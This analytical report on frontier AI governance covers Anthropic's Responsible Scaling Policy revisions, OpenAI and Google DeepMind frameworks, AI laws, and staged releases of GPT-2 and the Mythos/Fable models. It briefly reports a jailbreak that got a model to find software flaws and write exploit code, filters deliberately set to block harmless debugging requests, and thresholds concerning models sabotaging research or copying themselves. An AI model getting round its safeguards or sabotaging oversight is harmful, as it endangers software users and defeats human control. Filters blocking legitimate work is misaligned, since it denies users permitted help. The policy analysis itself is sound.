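Carlsmith mainly recommends building the ability to slow AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it. People can accept this without wanting a pause today, because the argument is about the value of having the option. A single developer can restrain itself by using its lead for safety work or by dropping out of the race, but a lead gives it only limited time, and the developers still racing remain dangerous. He therefore puts more weight on collective restraint, with standards for resuming development as well as for stopping it.

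Critics object that nobody could enforce such restraint, because countries might cheat in secret, withdraw when it suited them, or never join. Carlsmith takes this seriously, especially because research on algorithms is hard to monitor. He replies that training advanced AI takes many chips from a concentrated supply chain, which gives governments something to control, and that national regulation is easier than a treaty. Even a temporary slowdown could be worthwhile. He estimates that a further year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one weighs that reduction against other threats to civilisation or against ordinary deaths.

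Another objection is that restraint would help authoritarian states catch up. How strong this objection is depends on how bad their victory would be. Suppose a country values a future it leads at 1, extinction at 0 and a future led by its rival at $v$, and expects mutual restraint to produce something halfway between the two futures. With Carlsmith's risks, rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth $0.45(1+v)$, so restraint is better if $v$ is above about 0.11. A country that considers its rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction would rush even if it trusted the rival to wait.

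For a country with $v$ at 0.5, the decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to rush. If it would always win by rushing, it should wait as long as it puts that chance below 37%. Verification can help lower that chance. But Carlsmith warns that a body strong enough to enforce restraint worldwide could itself concentrate power dangerously, so there need to be limits on who can use the means of enforcement.

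Winter and Bullock's advice that governments should prepare early also applies to measures for slowing development, such as inspections and chip monitoring. If work on these begins only when one side is close to deploying, the side that is behind already has its strongest reason to rush.

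## What must be in place first under developers' policies and the law?

Most frontier safety policies contain promises not to take a step until a safeguard is ready. To turn such a promise into a precedence constraint, a planner needs to know which safeguard is required, which step it must precede, who decides that it is ready, and what exceptions allow the developer to proceed without it. Who decides and how the exceptions are worded matter as much as the safeguard itself, because a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to decide that the safeguard is good enough or that an exception applies.

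### Anthropic's policy before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, tied both training and release to the company's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it had the protections their level required. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more computing or better algorithms, so the rule also covered models that it never sold.

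Anthropic itself judged whether the protections were adequate, and it left room for an exception in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cite the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor is developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it.

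According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The required safeguards also depended on who would have access to the model. Before a general release under ASL-3, the misuse protections had to survive intensive attempts by testers to break them. Access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted customers.

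Version 2.0 also removed an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. The first version required them once a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them, so reaching that level would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

The exception concerning rivals became wider. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

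In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it activated ASL-3 with its higher levels still largely undefined, which would have broken the earlier promise but did not break the revised policy.

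After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the central promise that Anthropic would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. For each of four thresholds, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every developer should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table includes revisions up to July 2026.

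| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
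| Sabotage important work, for example inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that models will not do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Record and check critical development work, test models and safeguards, and pursue ambitious security projects | Make a strong argument covering outside users, thieves, employees and the models themselves |

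Only the first two rows of Anthropic's own plan resemble the old rule, because they keep specific protections in place. Most of the rest describes work that Anthropic will do, but no release depends on it. The recommendations come closer to precedence constraints, but they don't list the safeguards that would make an argument strong enough. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument. Other companies using the same standard would also judge their own.

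Version 3 relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis, so staff may already be using the model by then.

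Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the danger that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve. This makes that argument harder to use, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

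An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, defined by the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are managing the risk well, it must at least match their protections before continuing. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

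The exceptions can be compared as logical rules. Let $A2$ be public release, as before, and $S$ the stronger safeguards. $R$ means that Anthropic has established that a rival lacks equivalent safeguards and that its own added risk would be small. $L$ means that it has the evidence the new appendix requires, either of its own lead or of its rivals' good protections. Roughly, the two versions are

$$\text{Version 2:}\quad \mathsf{Always}\big(A2 \rightarrow (S \lor R)\big)$$

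$$\text{Version 3:}\quad \mathsf{Always}\big((A2 \land L) \rightarrow S\big)$$

They differ most when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals to establish either $R$ or $L$:

| What Anthropic can establish about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| All comparable rivals have strong safeguards | Safeguards required | Anthropic must match its rivals |
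| A close rival lacks the safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if it adds little risk | No delay required |
| Not enough to tell | Safeguards required | No delay required |

Williams and Freund describe the same shift as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the last row may be the most important.

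### The dispute over the pause promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. In Gan's race model, one company's restraint still lowered the chance of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would.

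Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had pushed for it for about a year, partly because he thought the old rule distorted the tests. Staff were under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because a finding that it had would have forced the company to stop or slow down, at great cost. He does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

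Any precedence constraint has this problem when the party that wants to take the step also judges the safeguard. Removing the constraint relieves the pressure, but having someone else judge the safeguard would also relieve it and would keep the constraint. Anthropic replies that no established organisations do this kind of review. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

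Karnofsky also thinks that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Many parts of the company had cooperated on protecting models against misuse in order to meet ASL-3. The expected requirements for later levels included stopping state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND found that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible". If Karnofsky was right, a developer that reached those later levels would have had no safe step to take for some time, and its own rule would in effect have required it to stop.

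Supporters of the old rule would answer that it was meant to force a pause. Williams and Freund write that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act, whereas a report in which a developer admits high risk but defends a release will attract less attention. Karnofsky expects that a pause in the present political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He thinks developers may spend a long time unable either to show that the risk is low or to persuade anyone that it is high.

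The angriest criticism concerns trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. When a critic complained that the first policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

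Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and version 2 already contained the exception for rivals. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly promised to pause. Mowshowitz answers that the old exception applied when a rival was passing a threshold and Anthropic would add little risk, whereas the company is now willing to cross a threshold first. He would nevertheless rather Anthropic change the policy openly than break a promise later, and he thinks breaking a promise can be right and still reduce trust in the company.

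Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer the open change because keeping the promise and using its exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still judges its own work. They would have liked more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

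Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Amodei announced the pause alongside proposals for legislation. The pause shows that Anthropic can choose to wait without a binding rule, as version 3.1 explicitly left it free to do, but it can also choose to resume releases.

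### A threshold that Anthropic has met

Anthropic considers the new policy's automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling in the rate of AI progress and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow. In the policy's example, computing and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain ($9^2$).

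Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because Anthropic intends the threshold to detect self-reinforcing progress.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold yearly gain against a threshold of 81-fold, but the difference is too small to mean much given the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.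 It thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a filing to US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives the company a safety margin, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test scores. But Zinner notes that outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not named the models or published how much acceleration it expects.

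Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed this threshold without the required safeguards. Under the new one, it must carry out its own plan from the fourth row of the table of thresholds. The plan includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models.

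Anthropic set dates for much of this work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it can change. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic anticipated automated research as soon as early 2027 in the first roadmap and aimed to be moving towards full internal records by January 1. It declared the threshold met seven weeks before January 1. The records could still be in place before the models it forecast, but the policy does not require development to wait for the records.

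Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. This supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

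If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must also give at least one independent reviewer nearly complete access. The review does not have to come before a release. The reviewer may publish its criticisms but must keep trade secrets confidential.

Earlier reviews show why the terms matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had earlier reviewed a different part of the August report. They disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed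 publication but had removed nothing.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework still make some steps conditional on safeguards. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

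| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must wait | Release of a model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity; further development of one with "Critical" ability | External release of a model that has reached a critical capability level, until it has an adequate safety case |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | A governance body within the company |
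| Internal use | "High" cyber ability requires protection against the model pursuing its own aims before large-scale internal use | Large-scale internal use needs a safety case at advanced levels of AI research ability |
| Exception when rivals lack safeguards | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival | Adoption of the framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar protections |

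OpenAI's rule for "Critical" ability is closest to Anthropic's old promise. The company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI gives up little under this rule until a model reaches that level, so the rule's strength is largely untested.

The exceptions differ in how far they let safeguards weaken. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. If the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 50%. A rival with the same rule could not then cite OpenAI to justify going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. Google DeepMind's exception sets no such minimum. It also does not specify how many other organisations must adopt similar protections, or how similar they must be, so an outsider would struggle to show that Google DeepMind had used the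 exception wrongly.

### What the law adds

The main laws differ in whether a safeguard must come first:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it put steps in order? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, in general terms: developers must assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Yes: signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
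| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Indirectly: developers must follow the frameworks they publish |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Mostly disclosure, on California's model |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No: it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

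The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into steps. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and checks each model against them. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. It normally sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office before release, but the office doesn't have to approve the report first. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

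This is the clearest legal precedence constraint on the list, although the developer is the first to judge whether it has complied. The Commission can challenge that judgement, which no outsider can do under a purely voluntary policy. If the Commission does so only after the developer has published the weights, a recall will not reach copies people already have.

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report about each new model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small compared with the revenue from a successful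 model.

When the law requires a company to follow its published framework, the company's own rules about which safeguards must come first can become legally binding. Those rules are still hard to enforce if they are vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking such a law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and critics argued that its framework therefore required protections against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

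The law may also apply to a different document from the one people debate. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes the RSP as voluntary. A promise that appears only in the RSP may have less legal force than one that Anthropic repeats in the compliance framework. This gives any developer a reason to put its firmest promises in the document that regulators don't enforce.

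In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and followed California's approach. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both state laws also face federal pressure, because President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

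The White House accord constrains the order of releases and safeguards the least. It calls for audits and board oversight, but a company can put both in place while it releases a model, so the release does not have to wait for them. The accord sets no penalties, so a signatory that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

### Who can rewrite the constraints?

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a safeguard can break its rule, use an exception or change the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 19 weeks after version 3.0.

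Karnofsky disputes that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since the 2026 rewrite took about a year of effort. Internal resistance like this is a real obstacle, but it depends on the people involved and could disappear in an emergency. The four later revisions were smaller. Anthropic presented the first of them as a clarification, but even a clarification can matter when it changes what counts as crossing a threshold.

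SB 53 allows such changes too. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must follow its current framework, so breaking a commitment is illegal, but replacing it with a weaker one may be legal. The EU code also lets developers rewrite their frameworks, but the AI Act still applies, and the Commission can still object that the risk is too high.

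A notice period for policy changes would make voluntary promises harder to drop. Suppose a developer learns that its next model, due in three months, needs a safeguard that will take five months to build. If it can change its policy immediately, it can remove the requirement and release the model on time. If weaker rules took effect only after six months, it would do better to finish the safeguard and release the model two months late. The notice period has to be longer than the time needed to build the safeguard, or weakening the rule will still be faster. The period could apply only to changes that weaken protection, leaving the developer free to strengthen its rules or correct mistakes at once.

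## What have staged releases shown?

The time between release stages is useful only if what the developer learns could change its next step. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models in 2026 show what developers have learned between stages and how often they acted on it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model because of possible malicious uses. It published a much smaller version instead, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for publishing the full model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

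According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first withheld the model, then moved in May to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI wanted to learn before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | How researchers, other developers and possible abusers would react |
| May | 355 million | 23% | How easily people could produce convincing text, and how soon others would build similar models |
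| August 20 | 774 million | 50% | Whether readers believed the text, and whether software could detect it |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | (last stage) |

OpenAI gave selected research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. In one study at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to publish the full model. But a small increase in credibility over a version that is already public doesn't show that the public version was safe.

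Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four different ideologies. This showed that the model could be misused, but it did not show that anyone was misusing it.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text written by the full model, but OpenAI considered this too low to rely on the detector alone. False alarms would also have been common, as at the release gate. If 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, about five out of six flags would be wrong.

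By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. This was weak reassurance, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and a careful propagandist would have left little trace.

Some other organisations followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's six-month timeline records that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing the large version, and that the makers of a similar model called Grover also held back their largest versions. But two days after the August release, two researchers from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger language model. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, anyone with modest technical skill could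 already get a model with that level of ability. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give other developers a full example of the process.

OpenAI therefore did learn things between stages, but what it learned only made it more willing to continue. The episode also can't show whether the caution was necessary. The lack of visible misuse might mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody detected the misuse. Since GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, its release provides little evidence about whether stronger models can be released safely.

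A leak can also end a staged release early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

### Giving Mythos to defenders first

Anthropic applied the same idea to a much more dangerous ability in Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists launch partners that include Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 50 organisations received Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) supported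 the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, arguing that software makers needed time to prepare.

Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic dropped that condition the next month, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. This let partners warn others who used the same code, but it also risked alerting attackers.

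At launch, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software and other important programs. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

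Anthropic published more complete figures for a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Flaws in open-source software, up to May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
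| Of the disclosed flaws, patched | 75 |

Most of the model's warnings were correct, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Anthropic pointed out that many disclosures were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch.

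Companies fixing their own code were faster than volunteer maintainers. Customers of a new Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. Volunteer maintainers therefore have a much lower deployment rate in the head-start formula than companies with their own security staff.

This information changed Anthropic's next step. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. It also added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the project, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. New members had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

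More members also meant more places where access could leak. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 members and 18% with 200. Neither the May nor the June update mentions any leak or unauthorised use, though a company's own progress reports are weak evidence that none happened.

### Between finding a flaw and fixing it

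The PHP flaws of October 2026, which security researchers found with the help of AI, show that information about a disclosed flaw can leak before the flaw is repaired. When that happened, the PHP team could only release the patches a day earlier than planned.

Once the patches were out, attackers tried to exploit the flaws on many servers. By October 26, they had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Quick patching may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit outside particular conditions. Some attackers may also have got in unnoticed, so six days without reports of mass exploitation don't prove that the order was safe.

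Mythos Preview put many more flaws in the same position. On May 22, maintainers knew about 455 serious flaws for which Anthropic had not yet found a patch. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking before its repair, at least one leak would be almost certain, and four or five would be expected on average. Most would probably do less damage than the PHP flaws. But a developer that discloses flaws faster than maintainers can fix them leaves more flaws open to leaks, even if it handles each disclosure correctly. A planner should therefore limit both the number of open disclosures and how long each stays open.

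### General release before the patches were complete

On June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. In the five-step example, public access had to wait for both the misuse filters and the patches. Anthropic waited only for the filters. As long as the filters work, an ordinary user can't use the model to exploit unpatched software, but the patches no longer provide a second protection if the filters fail.

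*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used separate AI systems as filters to check conversations and block harmful ones. It set these filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, such as some ordinary debugging, so that a dangerous request would have to look very safe to get through. This safety margin on individual requests was much larger than in any earlier Claude release. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on these protections.

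Anthropic also kept customer data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

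The timing is still puzzling. In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) made a similar observation about the change since April. The testers must have started before June 2, so the final results may have arrived during the following week. But Anthropic had not published in advance what results would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the standard or the company had changed it.

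At Commey's standard rates, a nine-week window gives defenders only about a one-in-three chance of finishing before attackers get a substitute or the public gets the model. But Fable's release did not end the window as long as its filters held, because they kept the hacking ability from the public. The filters needed to hold only until somebody released a comparable model without such filters, which Anthropic expected within six to 12 months. Seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also a strong hacking tool. It is hard to say whether that ended the window, because the two models have no test in common.

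### A recall after three days

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government intervened. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

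Anthropic complied but disagreed. In its tests of the method, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit. On that evidence, the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability, and the public was still in a safe state. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so most public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

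In response to the evidence, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Decoder reports that the new filter also rejected more harmless programming requests. Later in the year, Anthropic loosened its biology filters so that they blocked far fewer legitimate questions. Both problems became clearer once the public was using the model, which supports Gans's case for learning through use.

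Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours because it hosted it, but the withdrawal was disruptive. The company says the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Defenders also lost Mythos 5, although they could still use the older Mythos Preview. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26, but on June 30 Anthropic was still working to restore access for other partners in the US and abroad. The order closed both the vetted and public tiers, although the reported problem was only in the public one.

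Anthropic and several partners then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The scale could help a government decide in advance when to demand a recall. The Amazon method would presumably score low on the first measure, but a method that gave users most of Mythos's hacking ability would justify a much faster response.

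### One model in two tiers

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, an arrangement the company introduced in June. When Fable's filters flag a request about hacking or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams and life scientists whose work is affected can apply for fewer restrictions through a separate programme for each field.

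This lets the public use the model for other work while its riskiest abilities stay in the vetted tier. But a successful jailbreak turns Fable into something close to Mythos.

A restriction tied to a model's name can also go out of date. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper general-purpose model, later scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also scored higher on a test of simulated attacks and a test of protein design. A rule that restricted only "Mythos" models would have left Opus 5.5 unrestricted. Anthropic's programme for security professionals now covers Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as well. Access rules should therefore depend on a model's tested ability.

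OpenAI began with a wider group. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was already generally available with filters. People who verified their identity could use the model for security work that the filters might otherwise block. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

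| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, February to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to the underlying model | None at first | Already available, with filters |
| Vetted users | About 50 organisations | Planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| What vetting gave them | A stronger model than the public had | Fewer restrictions on security work |

OpenAI's approach reaches small defenders sooner, which matters because volunteers maintain much important software. But thousands of users are harder to watch than 50. If each of 3,000 users has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. OpenAI's approach is safer when the public filters are reliable or the model's extra ability is modest. Anthropic's restricted preview made more sense in April 2026, when the model was much better at hacking than public ones and the company had no adequate filter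 for it. The two approaches have since become more alike, because Anthropic now also sells a filtered model to everyone and loosens the filters for approved users.

### The November pause

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. Amodei gave no end date for the pause, which is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to training the next model.

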